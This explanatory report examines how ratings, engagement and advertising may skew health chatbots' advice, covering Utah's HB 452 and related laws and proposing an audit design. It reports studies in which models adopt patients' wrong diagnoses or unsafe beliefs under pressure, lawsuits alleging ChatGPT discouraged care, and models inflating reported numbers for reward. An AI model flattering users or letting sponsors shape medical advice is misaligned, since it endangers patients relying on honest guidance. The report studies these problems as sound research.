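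Martinez argues that the ratings give doctors an incentive to prescribe unnecessary drugs, since patients choose between doctors with 4.7 and 4.9 stars. The study does not show that doctors responded to that incentive. It compares ratings after different visits, and patients with more alarming symptoms may have been more likely to get an antibiotic and more grateful. Even if the antibiotics did raise the ratings, the doctors may have prescribed them out of habit, or because they could not examine a throat properly by video. Martinez's team suggested leaving these visits out of doctors' overall ratings. If a company did this for some doctors and their prescribing fell, that would be much better evidence that ratings influence prescribing.

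This second step is less uncertain with a chatbot, because a doctor may ignore ratings, whereas a developer that trains a model on ratings deliberately makes highly rated answers more common. If patients rate an unnecessary treatment more highly than an explanation of why they don't need one, the training will push the model towards recommending the treatment unless another training signal outweighs the ratings.

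In the later, more encouraging study, Included Health trained its clinicians to avoid unnecessary antibiotics and explain their decisions to patients. These clinicians prescribed antibiotics far less often than American Well's doctors had, and still received five stars in 95% of 47,695 rated visits. The two groups are not directly comparable, because the later study covered only visits for colds and bronchitis by patients who had no other reason to need an antibiotic. Several of its authors worked for Included Health.

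The gap in five-star ratings was small, but according to Kambam and colleagues, patients who received no prescription gave 67% of the one-star ratings while making up 23% of the visits. A chatbot trained mainly on complaints would therefore get a much stronger signal against withholding treatment than the average rating suggests.

### Agreement with a self-diagnosis

Recent tests show that the models behind chatbots still give in to patients. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 medical cases, rewritten as if the patient were describing their own symptoms. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses. A simulated patient then sent three messages insisting on a particular wrong diagnosis, without adding any symptoms, and the model updated its list after each one.

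On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to the top of the list in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when that diagnosis was a plausible alternative. The models that free users of ChatGPT and Claude were getting at the time did better. GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the plausible wrong diagnosis in 15.7% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7%. When the patient claimed to have a disease that the researchers had invented, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted it, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it 2.8% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, accepted it half of the time.

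How patients presented themselves also affected how often the models agreed with them. The models agreed 43% of the time with patients who said that their case was rare and that doctors had dismissed them for years. Real patients with rare diseases often have that history, so a developer cannot fix the problem by training a model to distrust them.

When patients suggested a plausible alternative diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, usually to a third disease rather than the one the patient had suggested. Some of these changes may have been improvements, since many cases were hard and the model's first answer could have been wrong. But the patients had given no new medical information to justify a change.

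A second test concerned health decisions. Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, wrote 600 conversations in which a patient presses the model to agree with an unsafe belief, such as that they can ignore a worrying symptom. The table shows how often 20 models agreed at each stage.

| The patient's message | Answers that agreed with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| Asks about the belief | 5.9% |
| Cites their own past experience | 58.5% |
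| Says that friends and family think the model is overcautious | 39.0% |
| Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models could usually give the safe answer, since they did so when first asked. The drop at the third message is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly half of the answers at that stage were too vague to classify as safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4-Mini did best, agreeing in 21.9% of its answers, but it still gave at least one unsafe answer in half of its conversations. An explicit instruction to avoid sycophancy lowered the average for all models from 58% to about 44%.

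These rates may overstate the danger. Another model graded the answers and counted any that supported the unsafe belief as unsafe, even if they also contained warnings. Most of the 20 models were small or open-weight models that few patients use. Few patients would argue through four rounds, though those who do may be the most determined to avoid a doctor.

Both tests measure sycophancy, but neither can show whether training on users' ratings caused it or whether more commercial pressure would have made it worse.

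### Reassurance and the end of a conversation

Some anxious users may return to a chatbot because it comforts them. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* describes how this could happen in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). A user asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle, and the chatbot discusses some remote possibilities and reassures them. A therapist would try to help the patient discover that the feared outcome does not happen, but the chatbot treats the fear as a reasonable question. The user then has reason to ask again the next time they touch a door.

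An engagement metric would count each of these returns as a success. However, the paper is theoretical and does not measure how often such users come back. No known study has compared how often anxious people return to more and less reassuring chatbots.

The closest evidence concerns delusions. *Characterizing the spiral* cites research that found longer conversations when chatbots endorsed users' delusions or attributed grand significance to them. The endorsement may have kept people talking. Alternatively, people with strong delusions may both talk for longer and draw more endorsements, so the correlation does not show whether endorsement lengthened the conversations.

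Evidence is weaker still on whether chatbots avoid ending a conversation or sending the user elsewhere. In the MedPRESS test, models did worst when patients played down symptoms and resisted seeking care. This shows that models abandon advice to see a doctor under pressure, not that they withhold it to keep a user talking. Many chatbots end an answer by offering to do something more, such as drawing up a diet plan. Such an offer may be useful to someone with mild heartburn but could delay someone with chest pain from calling an ambulance. No known study has tested whether training for engagement makes chatbots more likely to make such offers instead of referrals.

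### Whether returning users reward accuracy

Companies can reply that users do not return to a chatbot that gives them bad advice. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI concluded that it had looked only at immediate reactions and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Users who like a flattering answer at first may regret it later. The antibiotic studies offer some support for the companies' reply. CIDRAP's *Telemedicine study raises stewardship concerns* (2019) covers a study of more than 12,000 online visits for children. As in Included Health's results, antibiotics went with higher ratings, but pediatricians prescribed fewer antibiotics than other doctors and received better ratings.

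Retention is still an imperfect guide, because most minor illnesses clear up whatever the advice. Suppose 1,000 people describe worrying symptoms and 20 of them have a serious condition. The table compares three hypothetical chatbots. It assumes that a chatbot loses half of the people whose serious condition it misses, because they blame it, and one in ten of those it sends to a doctor unnecessarily.

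| Chatbot | Sent to a doctor | Serious conditions missed | Users lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassures everyone | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Cautious | 200 | 0 | 18 |
| Cautious and more accurate | 60 | 0 | 4 |

The most accurate chatbot has the highest retention. If the company cannot build that one, however, the chatbot that reassures everyone has higher retention than the cautious one, even though it misses all 20 serious conditions. Cerebral's case was similar in one respect, because its retention figures could not show which patients needed a stimulant and which merely wanted one.

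Developers have started to measure sycophancy directly, which avoids some of this problem. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it had learned how many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus. Anthropic has used an automatic classifier to check conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes, it found sycophancy in 9% of them, including 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

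That 9% cannot be compared with the rates in the two medical tests, because every patient in those tests was wrong and kept insisting. In ordinary conversations, many users are right or do not argue, so a model has fewer chances to give in. The average can also be low even when the rate is high among the few users who are most mistaken about their health.

### Lawsuits over ChatGPT's health advice

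Several people have sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Their claims are allegations, and complaints quote the messages that best support the plaintiff's case.

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued in July 2026. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o diagnosed Winters with a nervous system disorder and advised staying in a recliner and moving little. It also alleges that ChatGPT included fewer disclaimers as the conversations grew longer, discouraged Winters from seeking care, and called tenderness in the groin "not something dangerous". Hours later, on July 13, 2025, Winters nearly died from blood clots in the lungs. Doctors reportedly thought immobility had probably caused the clots.

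The complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave some of this advice to keep Winters engaged. The messages alone cannot prove that, because a model could make the same errors through poor medical reasoning or ordinary sycophancy. The withdrawn update cannot explain the advice from that summer, because OpenAI had removed it more than two months before the emergency. If the allegations are accurate, the version OpenAI restored also had serious problems.

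Other suits make related claims. David Rosenthal, of Washington state, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and reassured him about ignoring a doctor's advice, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. In May 2026 a Texas couple sued over their son's fatal overdose.

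OpenAI said in response to the Winters suit that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuit as Texas Couple Alleges ChatGPT Role* reports that OpenAI said the same about the overdose, which it called heartbreaking, and added that it had kept improving its safeguards.

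To show that a financial motive affected the advice, the plaintiffs would need OpenAI's internal records showing what it rewarded in training, which usage figures it considered before each release, and whether staff warned that a change would make medical answers worse. Prosecutors had that kind of evidence against Practice Fusion. The lawsuits could reveal similar records if they get far enough for the court to order OpenAI to hand them over.

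## Disclosure rules: Utah's law on mental health chatbots

Disclosure rules make a company reveal its financial interest when it gives advice, while a lawsuit can expose its motives only after the harm. Utah's House Bill 452, in force since May 7, 2025, requires companies to label advertisements in conversations with mental health chatbots and restricts how they choose those ads. Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbots in Check* reports that the state's work with a mental health chatbot for students, under its first agreement to relax rules for an AI company, helped shape the bill.

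### Which chatbots the law covers

The Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) defines a mental health chatbot as one that uses generative AI to hold conversations like the confidential ones a person would have with a licensed therapist. The definition also requires that the supplier present the chatbot as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe it can. The law excludes software that only delivers scripted exercises, such as guided meditations, or only matches people with a human therapist.

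Utah's law clearly covers an app sold as an AI therapist, but it does not cover a chatbot that only explains blood tests. It is less clear whether the law covers ChatGPT. OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as therapy, but many people use it for emotional support, and a court might decide that a reasonable person would expect it to help with anxiety.

General health advice is outside the law, although KFF found that more people ask AI about physical health than about mental health.

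### What it requires of an advertisement

A company may advertise a specific product in a conversation only if the chatbot clearly labels the advertisement as such and discloses any sponsorship, business affiliation or agreement to promote the product.

A stricter rule bars the company from using anything a Utah user types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, even if the user consents. ChatGPT's advertising system matches ads to the conversation, which Utah's law would forbid in a mental health chatbot. The company also may not sell users' messages or share them with third parties, with limited exceptions for health information, such as sharing what a contractor needs to keep the chatbot working.

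Suppose a Utah user tells an AI therapy chatbot that they have slept badly since their divorce. The chatbot suggests getting up at the same time every day, then recommends a sleep app whose maker pays the chatbot company $30 for each new subscriber. Whether this is legal depends on details the user may never see.

| Version of the reply | Result under Utah's advertising rules |
|---|---|
| Recommends the sleep app without a label | Illegal |
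| Labels the advertisement and discloses the payment, but the company chose it because the user mentioned sleep | Illegal |
| Shows the same labelled advertisement to every user, whatever they write | Legal |
| Recommends a specific licensed therapist who pays the company for referrals, without a label | Apparently legal |

A user could spot the missing label in the first version but couldn't tell the second from the third, because they differ only in how the company chose the advertisement. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to examine the company's software or compare advertisements across many conversations.

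The fourth version is possible because the advertising section does not prohibit a chatbot from recommending help from a licensed professional, "including a specific licensed professional". This exemption has a good purpose, since a chatbot should be free to send a suicidal user to a therapist. But it applies even if the therapist pays for the referral or works for the chatbot's owner. A company that owned both a chatbot and an online clinic could therefore send users to its own clinicians without the advertising label and disclosure it would need to recommend its own vitamins.

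Another exception covers advertisements for the chatbot itself. A company may use a conversation to decide whether to show one, so it could offer a paid plan just after a user describes a bad night. But it may not use the conversation to tailor the advertisement's wording.

### Penalties and enforcement

Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation or take it to court. A court can order the company to stop, give up the money it made from the violation and pay the state's legal costs. Breaking an order can cost the company up to $5,000 per violation.

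The law does not define what counts as one violation. Suppose 10,000 Utah users receive the unlabelled recommendation and 200 of them subscribe, earning the chatbot company $6,000. If the whole campaign is one violation, the largest fine is $2,500, though a court could also take the $6,000. If each reply is a violation, the largest fine is $25 million.

As of early December 2026, there is no documented fine or lawsuit under the law. Companies may be complying, or they may carry too little advertising for the state to have found a violation. There is also no documented amendment to the advertising section, and the Utah Code's *Restrictions on advertising* (2026) opens with the original wording. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), a broader bill on companion chatbots, did not become law.

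### Payments that involve no advertisement

HB 452 regulates advertisements for specific products, but a payment can change a chatbot's answer without producing anything that looks like an advertisement. For example, a sleep-app company could pay to supply the articles the chatbot retrieves about insomnia. The chatbot might then describe apps as the usual remedy and never mention a free course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The advertising section has no rule that clearly covers this kind of omission.

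The law also does not restrict training a model for approval or return visits. A related section, the Utah Code's *Mental health chatbots*, addresses this only as part of an optional defence. A supplier accused of unlawful or unprofessional conduct under Utah's licensing law can defend itself by showing that it followed a written policy and kept records of how it developed the chatbot. Among other things, the policy must describe how the supplier puts users' mental health and safety ahead of engagement metrics and profit.

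A bill in Congress, the *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), would cover more of these payments. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, introduced it in the House on August 25, 2026. It would apply to chatbots and AI search features whose operators have more than 50,000 monthly users. Operators would have to disclose when a payment influences an answer, even a general one, including when it causes the answer to leave out a brand. They would also have to disclose when a third party supplied or funded the system prompt, retrieved sources or training data under a commercial deal.

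*Magaziner Introduces Bill to Require AI Chatbots and Search Results to Disclose* (2026), an announcement from the Office of Rep. Seth Magaziner, gives the example of medical information that favours a drug because of a commercial relationship. The bill would require operators to keep an internal register of such deals and let users ask whether a payment had affected any answer. An injured user could sue for up to $1,000 per violation, or for their actual financial loss if that was greater. A court could triple the $1,000 if the company acted knowingly.

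The bill would probably not require Amazon to disclose anything when its assistant suggests an Amazon clinic. It defines a commercial arrangement as an exchange of money or something else of value that influences an answer, and a company promoting its own service may not have made such an exchange.

Companies may also not know when they have to disclose. In the Mount Sinai experiment, advertisements changed which drug the models chose, without any instruction to favour the advertised one. If a paid advertisement had that effect in a real product, the bill's wording would seem to require disclosure even if the company had not intended it. To comply, the company would have to test its chatbot's answers with and without the advertisement.

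### Other laws that could apply

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against deceptive advertising anywhere in the United States. Its Endorsement Guides say that people paid to recommend a product should clearly disclose this if the audience would not expect it. A company that hid that it was paid to recommend the sleep app would probably be deceiving users under this standard. Utah's labelling rule therefore adds less than the state's ban on using conversations to choose advertisements. However, the labelling rule lets the state impose fines quickly, whereas the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act unless the company has also broken a more specific rule.

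Authorities also use general consumer law against companies that share health data with advertisers, as the FTC did with Cerebral. In July 2026, Utah joined a federal lawsuit accusing the telehealth company Hims & Hers of sharing health data with advertisers and charging customers without permission, according to Iron County Today's *Utah Sues Hims & Hers Over Charges, Health Data* (2026). The case is not about a chatbot.

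When a drugmaker advertises a prescription drug, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require the advertisement to balance the drug's benefits with its risks, so adding the word "Sponsored" would not be enough. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants the FDA to ban such advertising to the public, points out that the agency rarely reviews advertisements before they appear. From 2017 to 2023, the FDA office responsible sent 40 warning letters, seven of them about sponsored social media posts. A chatbot's personalised answer would be even harder to monitor, because the regulator might never see it. The FDA rules would not apply to an ordinary sleep app, or to a chatbot that recommended a drug without the drugmaker's involvement.

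The European Union bans advertising prescription drugs to the public. EU law defines advertising to include information designed to promote a drug's sale, so paid praise in a chatbot's answer would probably count. The ban does not cover the sleep app. In *Advertising to the distressed*, Gross and van Kolfschooten (2026) describe a similar case, in which someone discusses insomnia with a chatbot and later sees ads for sleep supplements. They argue that the EU's main laws on data protection, AI and digital services do not directly address this use of emotional disclosures.

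That may understate the existing protection. EU data protection law generally requires explicit consent, or another specific legal basis, before a company uses someone's health data. The Digital Services Act also bars online platforms from using profiles based on such data to target ads, though it is unclear whether a private chatbot conversation takes place on an "online platform" in the legal sense.

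State legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). One, from the Kentucky Legislature (2026), nearly copied Utah's labelling clause. The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act* (2026) would ban the use of minors' personal data for targeted advertising. Gluck and Fryc (2026), who maintain the tracker, listed the bill as having passed committee by late August. eWeek's *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (2026) describes another federal bill, which would protect health data that people enter into AI services.

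| Rule | What it covers | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's HB 452 | Advertisements in mental health chatbots | In force |
| FTC rules on deception | Hidden payments for recommendations | In force; the Endorsement Guides explain the law but are not binding themselves |
| FDA rules on drug advertising | Drugmakers' advertisements for prescription drugs | In force; the FDA has proposed stricter rules for broadcast advertisements |
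| EU ban | Advertising prescription drugs to the public | In force |
| AI Advertising Disclosure Act | Paid influence on chatbot answers | Bill, introduced in August 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act | Targeted advertising based on minors' data | Bill, passed committee |
| Health and Location Data Protection Act | Sale of health data, including data from AI services | Bill, announced in June 2026 |

Congress could also override Utah's law. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Magaziner's bill would leave stronger state protections in place.

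### Whether a warning helps

Labelling rules rely on people being able to allow for a conflict of interest once they know about it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants estimated the value of each jar after seeing it briefly from a distance and getting advice from other participants who had examined it closely. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, while other advisers earned more when it was high.

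| How the adviser earned more | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | $16 | $14 |
| High estimates, without disclosure | $20 | $17 |
| High estimates, with disclosure | $24 | $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and guessed about $6 below it instead of $3. But the advisers responded to disclosure by raising their advice by $4, which more than offset the larger discount. Disclosure left the estimators with less money and the advisers with more. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt that a fair warning made exaggeration acceptable.

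Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009) found that it reduced bias when the person receiving the advice could punish the adviser. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and more of them avoided one when they would have to disclose it. This suggests that a labelling rule might do the most good by persuading companies to turn down payments they would be embarrassed to reveal.

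In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow the advice, partly because refusing would imply that the adviser was dishonest. Users may feel less pressure from a chatbot because they do not have to face it at the next appointment.

None of these experiments involved AI. A language model probably feels no guilt that a disclosure could relieve, but the people who write its system prompt might promote a sponsor more aggressively once a label is in place. Nobody has tested whether a medical chatbot's advice becomes more biased when its answers carry a label.

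### Whether users notice

A label cannot work if users miss it. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers, and 179 people used it for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some saw no advertisements, some saw unlabelled ones, and 58 saw answers with a blue "Sponsored" link in the bottom right corner.

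About half of the people in the labelled group did not notice the link, and at most four clicked on it. Because the group was small, the true share who would miss it could be from about 36% to 62%. Most people who received advertisements noticed products or brands in the answers, but many did not realise that these were advertising. One thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions".

Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than answers with no advertisements. Labelling the advertisements lowered their trust in the chatbot and their willingness to follow its suggestions, which gives companies a reason to make the labels easy to miss.

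This experiment tested one small link below answers that often ran to several hundred words, which might not meet Utah's "clear and conspicuous" standard. A sentence directly before the recommendation would probably work better. But the average conversation contained nearly eight advertisements, so participants had more chances to notice them than users of a chatbot that advertised only occasionally. The tasks were also not medical, and a person worried about a symptom might read either more carefully or less.

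Even when people notice the label, the benefit may be small. Suppose 10% of users would choose a sleep app after unbiased advice and 20% after a paid recommendation. If half of users notice the label and it completely cancels the recommendation's influence on them, 15% choose the app. If the company then promotes the app so strongly that 30% of those who miss the label choose it, the overall share returns to 20%.

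### Labels, registers and bans

The best argument for a label on each answer is that it reaches users when they are deciding and leaves the choice to them. A label works well for an advertisement beside an answer, because users can ignore the advertisement and still trust the answer. It is much less useful when the payment has changed the answer itself. Health advice is a credence good, so users who learn that a sponsor influenced a comparison of two drugs still cannot tell what an unbiased comparison would have been.

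Companies also should not rely on the model to add the label, since the models' answers in the flight tests often omitted the sponsorship. Ordinary software could add the label whenever a paid product appears in the answer.

A public register would list who pays each chatbot company, how much and for what. Journalists and researchers could then check for skewed advice where the payments make it likely. A register might have exposed Purdue's contract with Practice Fusion years before prosecutors did, or made it easier to punish the companies for hiding it. Magaziner's bill requires only an internal register, which would help investigators who already had a reason to ask for it.

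The main argument against a public register is that patients seldom use one. The United States already publishes drug and device companies' payments to doctors. In a national survey, Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues (2017) found that about 65% of patients had recently seen a doctor who received such payments, but only 5% knew whether their doctor had received any. A register would also miss a company's interest in its own clinic or pharmacy unless the rules required the company to list such interests.

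A ban protects people who never read a label or look at a register. Public Citizen's case against drug advertising cites a study of the 73 drugs advertised most on television, in which over 70% of the advertising spending went to drugs with low added benefit. This fits the earlier prediction that skew is most common among near-equivalent treatments. Companies may advertise these drugs heavily because doctors have little medical reason to choose them over the alternatives.

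But advertising can also prompt people to get care they need. Richard Kravitz and colleagues (2005) had actors visit doctors and report symptoms of either major depression or a milder reaction to stress. Public Citizen cites this experiment because actors who asked for a drug were more likely to get one. Among actors who reported the milder problem, 55% of those who asked for an advertised antidepressant were prescribed an antidepressant, compared with 10% of those who made no request. But among actors who reported major depression, 90% of those who asked for the advertised drug received at least minimally acceptable care, compared with 56% of those who made no request. A ban on advertising could therefore reduce both unnecessary and necessary treatment.

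A US ban would also face a constitutional challenge. Public Citizen argues that the First Amendment gives advertising only limited protection and does not protect misleading advertising at all. In 2002, however, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising certain pharmacist-made drugs, partly because the government had not shown that less restrictive rules would fail. A ban on accepting money to change a medical answer might be easier to defend than a ban on all health advertisements, because companies could still advertise openly beside the answer.

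Some states have gone further and banned the service. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that Colorado and four other states restricted AI therapy in 2026, following Illinois and Nevada. A ban prevents a chatbot that sounds like a licensed therapist from selling sleep apps to its patients, but some of those patients will take the same problems to a general assistant that carries advertising. Utah's law keeps the specialised chatbot available and prevents its owner from using what people confide in it to choose which advertisements to show them.

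## Testing for commercial skew: a design for an audit

Laws against paid influence are hard to enforce unless someone can measure that influence. An outside auditor could do so with paired tests like the Mount Sinai team's. The design proposed below combines published methods, but nobody has yet used it on a health chatbot.

### Choosing the cases

Most of the cases should have several acceptable answers, because the shifts in the Mount Sinai experiment were clearest when the choice was among reasonable drugs. One case might describe a 58-year-old with newly diagnosed high blood pressure and no other illness. Doctors who don't know which products have sponsors would list every suitable option for each patient, including generics, with prices.

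A few cases should have only one right answer, such as calling an ambulance for crushing chest pain. Others should need no treatment, so that any product the chatbot recommends is unnecessary.

The wording of the questions also matters, as *Curbside Chatbots* demonstrates. For this November 2026 audit of mental health advice, Matthew Flathers and colleagues wrote three versions of each of 19 cases, in the words of a clinician, a relative and a patient. They asked 41 models five questions about each version, three times each, and collected 35,055 answers. Because experts often disagree about mental health care, the team set no correct answers. Instead, it had 29 of the models rate long lists of treatments for the same cases and compared the ratings with the models' recommendations.

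The models mostly recommended treatments that they rated well, but the wording of a question could lead them to recommend a product. For a person under ordinary stress, models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 84% of answers when asked about apps, and in 6.5% when asked simply what they would recommend. When models mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, they used the brand name Zoloft in 35% of answers to patients and 17% of answers to clinicians. An auditor who wrote like a doctor would therefore underestimate how often patients see brand names.

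No sponsor was involved, so the audit cannot show commercial skew. Headspace may do well because of marketing, or because it appears often in the models' training data.

### Changing one commercial element

| Source of money | Version without the element | Version with the element |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | The patient's question | The same question, with an ad for one suitable drug in the context |
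| Referral fees | A list of clinics in the system prompt | The same list, with a note that one clinic pays for bookings |
| Drug-company partnership | An independent article about the illness | An article of the same length supplied by a drugmaker |
| Owner's own services | An account that gets clinic visits free | An account that pays for the same visits |

The advertising test needs a third version, in which an independent source gives the same facts about the drug. If this version changes the model's answer as much as the ad does, merely mentioning the drug is enough to change it. Removing exaggerated claims from ads would not solve that problem, so the company would have to keep ads out of the model's context.

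The auditor can also change two things at once. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026) describes an experiment that varied whether the user's question contained a belief that conflicts with the medical evidence. Adding an ad to half of each kind of question would show whether advertising has more effect on users who already want the product.

For longer conversations, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) offers a method in which one model plays the user and another rates the conversation. Researchers then rewrite a single message to see how the rest of the conversation changes. An auditor could use this method to test the effect of inserting a sponsor's offer halfway through.

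### What to record

For each answer, the auditor would record the first drug or provider named, the urgency of the advice, the cost to the user over a year, and whether the chatbot disclosed the commercial interest.

Rating how urgently an answer tells the user to seek care requires a precise scale, from home care to an ambulance. In the mental health audit, two people reading the same answer agreed only 77% of the time on whether it recommended consulting a professional. Drug names are easier to code, and a model can extract them from thousands of answers if people check a sample and nobody doing the coding knows which version produced each answer.

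The auditor should also record any numbers the chatbot gives for a treatment's benefits and risks. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how eight models report a number when exaggerating it can raise their score. Each model got a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver, which had to estimate the number. The model scored best if the estimate was too high by a fixed amount, such as 0.12.

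Economic theory predicts that an adviser in this position will be vague, because the receiver has no reason to believe a precise claim. With a bias of 0.12, the most informative message that theory allows is whether the number is above or below 0.26. The models instead tended to state the true number plus their bias, so 0.40 became 0.52. The results were almost the same whether the instructions emphasised honesty or the model's own payoff.

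The benchmark counts such messages as highly informative because a receiver that has seen many of them can subtract the 0.12. A patient who asks once cannot, so if the number were the chance that a drug would help, the patient would overestimate it by 12 percentage points. But the game had no medical content, and the models would not have scored better by being vague with this receiver, so it does not show what they would do if vagueness benefited them.

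The benchmark also shows how an automated measurement can fail. In one part of the study, the analysis program read "Interval 7" as the number 7, which made precise answers from GPT-5.5 look vague. The team corrected the mistake and added a check that used only the wording of the messages. *Just Ask for a Table* likewise reports three implementation failures that went unnoticed during a repeat of the flight tests. The auditor could add a similar check by counting drug names in the raw answers.

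### How many answers and how many cases

Suppose a chatbot names a drug in a share p₁ of answers without an ad and p₂ with one. The standard formula for the number of independent answers needed for each version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Rise to detect | Independent answers per version |
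|---|---|
| 35% to 47.6%, the average in the Mount Sinai experiment | About 236 |
| 35% to 40% | About 1,470 |
| 35% to 37% | About 9,040 |

An audit with 236 answers per version would miss a rise from 35% to 40% about four times in five. If a million people asked about a condition and the sponsored drug cost $300 a year more than the alternative, following all 50,000 extra recommendations would cost $15 million a year.

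Repeated answers to the same question may not be independent. If a model always names the same drug for the 58-year-old, asking 1,470 times reveals no more than asking once. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the margin of error on one popular test tripled after accounting for related questions. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of programming, repeated 36 tasks 13 times each. Depending on the model and the measure, those 468 results gave only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent ones.

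A paired test recovers some of this loss, because comparing two answers about the same patient cancels out differences between patients. Following Miller's approach, the uncertainty in the average rise is

variance = (B + W / K) / C,

where C is the number of cases and K is how many times the auditor asks each version. B measures how much the ad's effect differs between cases, and W measures the random variation between repeats. More repeats reduce only the second part.

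Suppose W is 0.2 and the ad's effect typically differs by 15 percentage points from case to case, so B is 0.0225. An auditor would need the following numbers to detect an average rise of five points.

| Repeats of each version | Cases needed | Answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 699 | 1,398 |
| 5 | 197 | 1,970 |
| 20 | 103 | 4,120 |
| 50 | 84 | 8,400 |
| Unlimited | 71 | Unlimited |

With 33 cases, the number in the Mount Sinai experiment, an auditor could not reliably detect an average rise of less than about seven points, even with unlimited repeats. The values of B and W are guesses, so the auditor would need to run a small pilot first. Making the model's answers less random could reduce the number of repeats needed, but Miller warns that this can change the model's behaviour and increase the differences between cases.

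An auditor who tests 20 sponsored products should expect about one false alarm even if none of them skews the advice. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes standard corrections for multiple tests and repeated answers.

The auditor should also decide in advance how large a skew would matter, because a large enough audit will detect even trivial skews. With 103 cases and 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 3.5 points. If the measured rise were zero, the auditor could rule out an average skew of five points on similar cases, but not a skew of three points.

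### Testing the product that people use

The mental health audit used no system prompt and sent its questions through the models' application programming interfaces (APIs), which let developers query a model directly. Consumer products add system prompts, memory and often web search, any of which could change the advice.

*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) compared the shopping advice that chatbots give through their consumer websites and their APIs. The researchers sent 117 real questions to ChatGPT and Gemini, three times each, through both. When ChatGPT's website and API received the same question at almost the same time, they had on average only 12% of their cited web domains in common, and usually none. The website and API may have used different models, so the study can't explain the difference, but it does show that an auditor can't assume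 that testing an API is equivalent to testing the consumer product.

ChatGPT also used the language of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of its product recommendations, compared with 7% for Gemini. A health audit should record this wording too, because an ad could lead a chatbot to present one drug as its pick without changing which drugs it lists.

An auditor can't insert a chosen ad into the live product, but could run controlled experiments on a copy supplied by the company, along with a smaller comparison of ordinary accounts with ads on and off. If the results differed, the copy might not match the live product.

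### What an outside test would miss

Suppose a company trains its chatbot partly on sales, and this raises a brand's share of recommendations from 35% to 50%. The auditor then tests the finished chatbot with and without an ad, and the brand gets 50% both times. The chatbot passes because the skew from training is present in both tests. Training for approval or return visits creates the same problem.

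Comparing the chatbot with its earlier versions could provide a clue. Flathers and colleagues plan to publish all the answers they collect, partly to allow such comparisons, since developers regularly retire old models. But a new version differs in many ways, and it may recommend a drug more often because the medical evidence for it has improved. The auditor would need the company's records to find the cause.

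| Access | What the auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| Current and past system prompts | Whether the company told the model to favour a product or clinic |
| Training goals and rewards | Whether approval, return visits or sales affected training |
| Results of experiments on users | Whether the company chose a version because it increased bookings or clicks |
| Contracts with advertisers, clinics and drugmakers | Who pays, and for what event |
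| Revenue by recommendation | Which answers earn the most, and so which cases to test |

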